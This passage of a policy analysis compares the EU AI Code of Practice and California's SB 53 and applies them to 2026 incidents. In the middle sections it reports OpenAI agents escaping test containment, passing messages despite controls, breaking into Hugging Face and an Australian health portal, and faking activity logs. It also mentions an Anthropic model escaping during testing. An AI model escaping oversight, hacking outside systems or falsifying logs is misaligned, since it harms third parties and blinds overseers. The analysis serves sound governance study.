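The criteria for the four compulsory risks must include capability thresholds, which the Code calls "systemic risk tiers". The company chooses the tiers, but they must be measurable and defined in terms of what the model can do, though the company may add other measures. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current abilities. For other risks, the company can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

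The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether risks are acceptable, and justify why this method keeps each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable. The chapter does not define "acceptable", so the company has considerable freedom, but it must give reasons that an official can read and dispute. SB 53 requires no such justification.

The risk judgement must include a safety margin. The chapter doesn't specify its size, but requires it to be appropriate and to account for three kinds of uncertainty: the model may become more capable after the tests, the tests may have missed some of its abilities, and people may get around the safeguards. A signatory could choose a margin like the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, or a much smaller one if it could defend the choice.

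Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must deal with them before going any further. It must do three things:

1. keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary;
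2. add safety or security measures;
3. identify and analyse the risks again, and make a new determination.

The EU Code sets out what happens after a bad result, which SB 53 leaves to each developer. A signatory to the Code has promised not to proceed with the model in that case, even if its own framework doesn't address the issue.

The promise is weaker for internal deployment. Measure 4.2 covers development and use as well as sale, but the full assessment is compulsory only before a model goes on the market and when something undermines an earlier assessment. Before then, the company may rely on quick tests unless the results warrant further assessment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, yet Article 55 covers risks from "development". A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether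 the Act covers a model that a company has used for months to write its own software but has never sold. The Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act to cover such a model.

### A model that reaches a tier

METR (2025) published an example framework based mainly on the chapter. Under that framework, a company compares its test results with its tiers, applies a safety margin and then decides whether to proceed. The example below follows the same steps with invented numbers.

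A company measures biological risk by giving its models difficult problems in weapons-related laboratory work and measuring the share they solve as well as a specialist would. Its second tier begins at 60 percent and its third at 85 percent. Under its framework, it will release a second-tier model only if outside testers spend three weeks trying to get past the safeguards and fail. Staff think their tests could understate a model's ability by up to ten percentage points, so they treat any score of 50 percent or more as reaching the second tier.

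The new model scores 54 percent, which is below the tier but within the safety margin, so the stricter rule applies. The outside testers get past the filters in two days. The risk is therefore unacceptable by the company's own criteria, and the company cannot release the model. It might offer the model only to vetted laboratories, if that restriction reduced the risk enough for the company to defend a new determination. Otherwise it has to withhold the model while its engineers improve the filters.

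After improving the filters, the company repeats the assessment, because the new filters may have weaknesses of their own. This time the testers try for three weeks to get past the filters and fail. The company determines that the risk is acceptable and launches the model. It sends the AI Office a report with the score, the margin, the test results and the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold, such as somebody publishing a reliable way around the filters. If that happens, the company must reassess the model and may have to restrict or withdraw it.

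The Code would put more pressure than SB 53 does on the weaker of the two companies compared earlier, which set a very high biological threshold. The company would have to justify why that threshold keeps the risk acceptable, even though the chapter's description of biological risk includes making weapons easier for malicious people to obtain. Promising only to consider measures would also not satisfy Measure 4.2. The company could still write an optimistic justification and launch the model, but the AI Office would have the test results and a written standard to use against it.

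### Safeguards, Model Reports and incidents

The safeguards must be robust enough for the way the company plans to release the model, including against users who try to retrain it or use prompts to get around its refusals. As with SB 1047, this requirement makes it harder to justify publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

Each company names the attackers its security is intended to keep out. These must include at least insiders and a criminal group roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing infrastructure for major cyberattacks. Insiders include AI models that try to copy their own weights. A company does not have to meet these security requirements for a model less capable than one whose weights are already public, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

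The company explains its decision in a Model Report, which the AI Office must normally receive by the time the model goes on the market. The report contains:

- a detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, including the safety margins;
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision;
- all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation;
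- any available reports from the outside evaluators;
- an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The company can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. Even a report sent on time can arrive on launch day, and the company does not need approval to launch, so officials may still be reading the justification while the public is using the model.

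The company must keep its report up to date. If it plans a change that could undermine its justification, it must complete a new assessment before releasing the changed model. For its most capable models, it must generally send an updated report every six months. Companies publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, whereas California requires a public report with each new frontier model.

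After a serious incident, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

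The deadline starts when the company learns that the model was involved or reasonably suspects that it caused the harm. Unlike SB 53, the Code requires signatories to report the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. Near misses have no deadline of their own, but the company may have to reassess its framework or update its Model Report after one. Its reports on serious incidents must also include any related patterns it has found, such as data on near misses.

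### How the drafts changed, and who signed

Independent experts wrote the Code under the AI Office's supervision and published three drafts before the final version, the first in November 2024. They changed their minds several times about which dangers to make compulsory, and the law firm Gilbert + Tobin wrote that they "seesawed" on the definition of systemic risk. The first draft listed versions of the four risks that remain, plus large-scale discrimination and the use of models to automate AI research. In the final version, discrimination is one of the examples that companies draw on when looking for further risks. Automating AI research is on the list of abilities that could be a source of risk, and the loss-of-control category mentions models that autonomously create or improve other models.

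The experts also shortened the text. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped the performance indicators that accompanied each measure in the second draft. The third draft still had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version of the chapter has ten. This reduction is weak evidence that the Code became more lenient, because the drafters were also trying to simplify its structure and the final text still includes the duty to stop when risks are unacceptable.

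Twenty-six companies were among the first to sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI. Many of the smaller signatories do not develop models with systemic risk, so the Safety and Security chapter has little effect on them.

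Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter, which can stop a release, but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* quoted the company's statement that it "supports AI safety". xAI objected to other parts of the Act and the Code, particularly the copyright rules, as harmful to innovation.

Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, with measures that went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu are also missing from the Commission's list. Signing would have required some of them to adopt a new approach to safety as well as produce new paperwork. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared eight developers with the Code that November and listed frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI,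 Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the code, so their signatures do not show that they would have accepted the same limits in an ordinary law. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories expected less regulatory scrutiny and smaller fines. Meta refused to sign and continued to operate in Europe, so the US administration exaggerated when it accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

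### What a company outside the Code must prove

Meta refused to sign the Code but is still subject to Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

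In practice, a company that has not signed the Code has to argue that its measures are about as good as the Code's, since the Code is the Commission's obvious benchmark. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that non-signatories compare their measures with the Code's and explain the differences. Non-signatories should also expect more requests for information, because the Commission knows less about how they work. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

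Non-signatories may have more freedom to decide whether to release a model. Suppose Meta assessed a model thoroughly, reduced its risks as far as it could and released it even though a significant risk remained. A signatory that did this would break Measure 4.2. Meta could argue that Article 55 requires it to mitigate risks but sets no level of risk above which it must not release a model. The Commission could answer that mitigation is inadequate if it leaves an unacceptable risk to the public. Meta might win that argument in court, but the Commission also has powers over the model that do not depend on the Code.

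### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not enforce it, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Companies had that year to work out with the AI Office how to comply. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

National regulators enforce most of the Act, but the Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. The Commission has had four main powers since 2 August 2026.

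Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documents a company prepared to comply with the Act, along with other information it needs. A signatory's Model Report is a good starting point for such requests.

Under Article 92, the Commission can require access to a model and test it, or appoint independent experts to do so, so it does not have to accept a company's own results. SB 53 gives Californian officials no right to test a model, even if they suspect that the developer tested it badly.

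*Article 93* in the European Commission's consolidated text lets the Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission can also request safeguards if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, and the company could not avoid that obligation by rewriting its framework.

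Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so if the company intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds information, refuses access to a model or ignores a request under Article 93. The Commission must take commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

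A "request" under Article 93 is therefore stronger than the word suggests, but it is still slower than a tripwire because officials have to notice the problem, gather evidence and decide to act. By then the model will often already be on the market or have public weights.

The EU amended the AI Act just before these powers took effect. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, delayed rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Some of those rules now apply from December 2027 and others from August 2028. The omnibus did not change Articles 51, 55, 93 or 101, or the dates for general-purpose models, so the duties described here were not delayed.

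The omnibus did change the Code's legal position slightly. It removed the Commission's power under Article 56 to approve a code through a formal legal act and give it general validity across the EU, on the grounds that codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption of compliance. The Commission must still assess whether a code is adequate and publish its assessment. It had already found this Code adequate, so signatories can continue to rely on it.

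The omnibus also gave the AI Office supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. When the office enforces the Act's rules for those systems, it can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. These powers apply to the systems rather than the underlying models, but an investigation of a system could well reveal problems with its model.

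### Whether the Code is too lenient or goes too far

Critics can fairly object that developers set their own criteria under the Code. A company picks its tiers, chooses the safety margin, runs most of the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable. It also has billions of dollars at stake in that decision. Words such as "appropriate" appear throughout the chapter, and the glossary defines "best practice" by what the providers of these models accept among themselves. If every major developer set its biological threshold too high, each could cite the others' thresholds to defend its own.

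The chapter's wording guards against some of this. The glossary defines "state of the art" as going beyond best practice to include the forefront of research, so a company cannot meet that standard merely by matching its competitors. The chapter also calls for a precautionary approach where the science is incomplete. Its measures must be interpreted in light of their purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk, so a company that exploited a loophole in the wording would have trouble defending itself. Outside evaluators provide a further check.

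These protections depend on the AI Office being willing and able to challenge a developer's technical judgement. The office needs people who can recognise when the testers behind a set of biological tests did not try hard enough, and developers can pay such people much more. The omnibus added a duty to give the office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", which leaves the amount to future budget negotiations. Without enough experts at the office, developers could justify accepting a risk in a long document that nobody seriously disputes.

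There is still reason to leave the first judgement with developers, who know their models best. A threshold fixed in 2025 could have been badly out of date by the end of 2026. A regulator that wrote every tier would also have to defend each one against the charge of lacking evidence, which Newsom made against SB 1047. The Code lets regulators learn from many companies' thresholds before setting any of their own.

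Meta made the opposite objection, that the Code goes beyond the Act. It has a point on several details. Article 55 does not mention risk tiers, outside evaluators, or forecasts of when a company's models will become more dangerous, and a company could plausibly assess and mitigate its risks without them. Meta could refuse to sign, but the Commission was likely to judge Meta's alternative measures against the Code, so measures that the legislature never voted on could become the normal standard for everyone.

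The objection is weaker for the acceptance decision. Article 55 already requires companies to mitigate systemic risk, and that duty would mean little if a company could record that a risk was intolerable and still release the model. The standard for sufficient mitigation had to be set out somewhere, and the legislature had chosen a code for that purpose. The legislature itself also gave the Commission the power to seek a model's restriction, withdrawal or recall, so a model could be halted without the Code. That power applies to Meta as much as to any signatory.

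## The 2026 agent incidents under Californian and EU law

On 21 July 2026, twelve days before the Commission gained those powers, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own, such as running programs and visiting websites. In September, Australia's prime minister revealed that in June another OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal. Neither break-in injured anyone, so most of California's reporting rule did not apply to them. In Europe, the main dispute is whether the law applies to a model that escapes during testing.

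### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, starting in May, agents in training found ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages, despite controls meant to prevent both. One internal team saw some of this in late May, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much it mattered. They fixed the flaws they had found and resumed testing.

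The tests measured how well the models could hack, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products. The agents were supposed to attack practice targets in isolation. Some got stuck, found a new way onto the internet and searched for the answers there. From 10 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. About 700 agents took part in the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

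Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the next day staff connected the intrusion with the company's own tests. OpenAI notified Hugging Face and, on 21 July, publicly admitted its involvement. By then someone had alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

### The Medicare portal

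The Australian breach was smaller, but OpenAI took much longer to report it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one government agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency and retrieved both public and non-public data.

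The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and the government said the agent had accessed no personal information, according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the data "was not sitting behind a particularly high fence", but he was concerned that the agent had bypassed that barrier without anyone asking it to.

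OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past agent activity. The company told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff first saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it arrived. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September, after speaking to OpenAI's chief executive, and said the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government.

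### Why SB 53 did not clearly apply

OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but SB 53 also covers models that a developer only uses internally. The obstacle is the law's definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories.

The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, which is reportable only if it leads to death or injury. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, but even if they had copied a model from it, the theft would not have been reportable without such harm.

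The second category is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' behaviour fits part of the definition of catastrophic risk well, since they carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But the known harm to Hugging Face was far below the act's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The third category is loss of control. OpenAI plainly lost control, and it described the episode as evidence that agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". But here too the act requires a death or bodily injury.

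The category on deception requires neither casualties nor major damage, and here the state had an arguable case. The law asks three questions about the model's conduct:

- **Did the model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring?** Exploiting a software flaw is not necessarily deceptive. However, the agents also faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local's account of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Faking logs is much closer to what the act describes.
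- **Did this happen outside a test designed to provoke it?** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* took the act to exclude the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is narrower than that, because it covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI's test invited the models to hack practice targets, not to mislead OpenAI. By contrast, when an Anthropic researcher challenged a model to break out of an isolated system, the escape was the point of the test.
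- **Did it show a materially higher catastrophic risk?** OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, which would help the state's case. The company could answer that models with reduced safeguards, chasing the answers to a test, had shown little about the chance of mass casualties. The act does not explain how large an increase is material or how to measure it.

The Medicare breach is easier to classify. It caused no injury or catastrophe, and if the agent deceived anyone, it was probably the operator of the Australian portal rather than OpenAI. California's law would therefore not have required a report. New York and Illinois copied California's four categories, so their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied either.

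### What California's officials and lawmakers said

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The evidence about faked logs became public only on 26 August, when OpenAI's full technical report and the METR and Redwood investigation came out. The office later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cyberattack to the state.

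Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, was less sure what the law covered. In December, the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) called it "unclear" whether any incident of the past year had met the threshold. Her new bill would widen the definition to include those incidents. The room for disagreement is a defect in the rule, because a developer who is unsure whether an incident qualifies can decide not to report it.

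Scott Wiener told KQED in July that he still considered SB 53 strong. By September he was arguing that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have worked better and would have covered the incident because of its "multiple state pathways". He is probably right, because SB 1047 counted a model acting on its own without a user's request as an incident, even if nobody was hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have disputed coverage under that bill too.

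Newsom's office answered that the governor had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The state attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the attack. He could do so without a reportable incident, but he had to learn of the attack from the companies' announcements.

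### Whether the EU's rules cover the same events

OpenAI has signed the EU Code of Practice, which requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if no one is hurt. The attack gave the agents control of a server and credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, so it almost certainly qualifies. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July, so its report would have been due by 25 July.

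How the AI Act itself applies is less certain. Its definition of a serious incident covers death or serious harm to health, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. A cyberattack counts only if it leads to one of these. The Commission could point to any personal data the agents obtained, or argue that compromised servers are damaged property, but it could not assume that breaching the Code also breached the Act.

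The Medicare breach is a weaker case even under the Code. The agent read some program files and figures that the government did not consider sensitive, and the effects were in Australia rather than the EU. If the breach did count as serious, OpenAI's report would have been due no later than 17 August, more than three weeks before Australia heard about it. But the report would have gone to the Commission, and Australia would still have depended on the Commission or OpenAI to pass on the news.

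A more basic defence for OpenAI is that the Act exempts models used in research or development before they go on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He called it a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting the agent into service.

An unnamed Commission official accepted part of this argument, saying "We won't enforce in the testing phase." But the official considers the Act enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The remarks by Scannell and the official come from a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

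The comparison makes sense as policy, but it is hard to find in the text. The exemption depends on what a company was doing with its model and whether it had put the model on the market, and an accident changes neither. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption for AI systems does not cover testing in real-world conditions. That exclusion helps the Commission only if a test meant to stay sealed off became a real-world test when its containment failed.

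The Commission may have a better argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. In its first announcement, OpenAI said that Sol had taken part alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol was already on the market. OpenAI later found that Sol agents had repeated one of the break-in techniques and copied private test data into a public dataset. The exemption for models not yet on the market would not obviously protect a company that lost control of a model it was already selling, even during an internal test.

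### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission had made its first known use of its new powers by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed it had asked some leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but did not name them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models got onto the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

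Both companies had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office had found the documents insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The questions covered outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use the models, and security, including whether the companies ran models in environments the models could not break out of. On 9 October the Commission also held a special meeting of its scientific advisers about loss-of-control incidents. The advisers worried that many incidents might be going unreported.

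Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

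Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Under that theory, the Commission would have to show that the companies should have foreseen what their models might do and contained them better, but not that the harm was serious enough to report. The research exemption remains an obstacle. The companies may also object that the break-ins happened before the Commission could enforce the Act, although the duty to assess risk already applied.

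### Reporting harm or reporting capability

SB 53 would have required a report to the state if OpenAI's agents had looked for answers on a hospital's servers instead of Hugging Face's, and a patient had died when the systems failed. The agents' abilities and OpenAI's mistakes would have been the same, so the report would have been required only because of where the agents happened to go. Winshell anticipated this problem in 2025, summarising the final rule on hacking as "no harm, no need to report".

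When only harm triggers the duty to report, the reporting deadline also starts late. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were getting onto the internet without permission. If California's 15-day reporting rule had covered this, the state would have heard by mid-June, before either break-in. The team might not have recognised what it had seen, and the state might have done nothing useful with a report. But someone outside the company would have had a reason to ask about containment before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.

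Reporting dangerous capabilities would not have been enough, because officials could have learned that a new model was very good at hacking without learning that it had already escaped. Developers also have to run risky tests to find out what a model can do, and both the American and European approaches encourage such tests. A useful reporting rule therefore needs to cover failures of control during testing, where California's deception rule has an exclusion and the EU's rules may not apply.

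The argument for California's narrow definition is that a broad one would produce more trivial reports than officials could handle. OpenAI's review of past activity covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", as quoted by Information Age. If one run in a million contained a minor breach, a broad definition would still produce thousands of reports. Most models that cheat take simple shortcuts, such as finding an answer on a public website. A company might also search its records less thoroughly if it were legally required to report every breach it found.

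This is a good reason not to make companies report every attempt to get around a restriction, but a much weaker reason to leave out successful break-ins at other organisations, which are far easier to define and presumably much rarer. California could require companies to report those break-ins without also requiring a report every time a model looks up an answer.

Companies voluntarily disclosed many of the known cases. OpenAI published a long account of its failures, gave outside investigators access and, in September, announced a new system for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents. But OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had responded. OpenAI agents also hijacked a German website in May,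 a case that became public through Reuters rather than OpenAI.

Since its disclosures, OpenAI has faced Bonta's investigation, a lawsuit under California's computer crime law that it calls meritless, and an Australian inquiry into whether prosecutors could charge it. Where the law lets other developers choose whether to disclose, their lawyers now have more reason to advise silence.

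## What the law required when developers reached their own thresholds

The break-ins of 2026 tested the rules on accidents. In November, Anthropic's announcement that it had met a capability threshold in its own safety framework tested a different part of these laws. The announcement involved no injury or escaped model. If-then commitments are meant for this situation, but neither the company's policy nor any law clearly required it to stop or delay anything.

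### The threshold for AI-accelerated progress

The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic worries that such a speed-up could make every other danger in its framework arrive very quickly. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since 8 July, the company can meet the threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has three conditions:

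- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate. The comparison is with the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, and with the rate it would otherwise expect.
- The automation of research could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

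Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain overall. At double the rate, the gain is 81-fold. If computing power still triples, methods have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one.

Researchers would have to speed up by even more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, tripling the rate of improvement takes about nine times the labour. Because new ideas get harder to find, she estimated that Anthropic's researchers would now need to speed up very roughly tenfold. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up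 of about twelvefold.

On 2 November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it had not found that any current model crossed it (杨, 2026, *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*). On 9 November, it wrote in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold. The next day, it filed an amendment saying that the company had met the threshold. It reached this conclusion from the abilities it expected later models to have and from how fast it was progressing overall, and not from the behaviour of its current models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

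### METR's evidence, and how much of it is public

Between the two filings, METR published the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI.

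That estimate is almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold, but METR's range extends well to either side, from roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 if the comparison includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also came from tasks with clear right answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

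Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a legitimate worry about a document that describes how to do AI research faster. But the redactions also mean that the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's own account, had several plausible interpretations.

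Anthropic could have defended an earlier announcement. The public version of its August risk report said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but said they might already have crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, concluded on 6 November that the company had crossed it.

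Anthropic had also been adjusting the definition. In February 2026 the threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took this to include doubling researchers' productivity, which by Cotra's reasoning would happen long before capabilities improved twice as fast. Anthropic excluded that reading in April. In July it also excluded cases where AI makes progress much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stays level or falls. Both changes are sensible because the company wants to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, but they also made the threshold harder to meet in the months before the company met it.

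### What Anthropic's policy required next

Meeting the threshold triggers a list of planned safeguards. Anthropic plans to complete ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers. It plans to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to assess its models' goals systematically, and for its own staff to outperform paid outside testers at finding ways around its safeguards. Most of these plans come from a separate roadmap, whose contents Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". The company grades its own progress publicly and has said that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

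Outside review is a firmer duty. If a risk report covers a model over the threshold and has significant redactions, at least one independent reviewer must receive a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. The reviewer cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company based its announcement of the crossing on future models and says its newest released model is still below the threshold, so this duty may not apply until a later model crosses it. The next risk report is due by February 2027.

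Anthropic also recommends that any developer at this point be able to show that even users backed by a powerful state could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model, that the developer's own insiders, including its chief executive, could not either, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself. Anthropic recommends these demanding standards for the whole industry, but writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to them.

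It promises to delay development and deployment in only two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- **Every close competitor is careful.** Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make that argument. It must then hold back until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

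Neither promise applies if two rivals are a few months behind Anthropic and one of them has poor safeguards, because Anthropic is then not clearly ahead and not every competitor is careful. That situation is both likely and dangerous, and the policy leaves the decision to pause to the company. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances. If it goes ahead partly because its competitors create similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

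Anthropic therefore has a capability threshold that becomes a tripwire only under certain market conditions. Meeting it may have helped the company commercially. 杨 observed that the disclosure both warned investors of possible safety constraints and supported Anthropic's claim to a technical lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the original prospectus as making AI that improves AI the core of the business plan. A company with that plan has much less reason to hide that it has met a threshold if meeting it does not oblige the company to stop.

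### What California and the EU added

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may not be that framework under the law. Anthropic calls the policy a voluntary framework and writes that it handles SB 53's requirements in "separate compliance frameworks". California's attorney general could argue that a published policy for managing catastrophic risk is a framework under SB 53 regardless of what Anthropic calls it. If that argument failed, the state could not use the requirement to follow the framework to enforce a promise that appeared only in the policy.

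Even if it succeeded, the attorney general would struggle to find a broken promise, because Anthropic had not promised to stop. The act has no specific rule about AI that accelerates research, and its definition of catastrophic risk covers that danger only indirectly, for example if a model evades its developer's control. Anthropic must send the state summaries of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the summaries are confidential.

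The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have come closer to requiring a report, because it set a 15-day deadline for reporting the first crossing of a threshold. If that clause had survived and Anthropic had listed this threshold in the document the clause covered, a report might have been due by 25 November, though Anthropic could have replied that no model had crossed a threshold yet. The statement instead appeared in a prospectus, where a company can be liable for misleading investors about its business.

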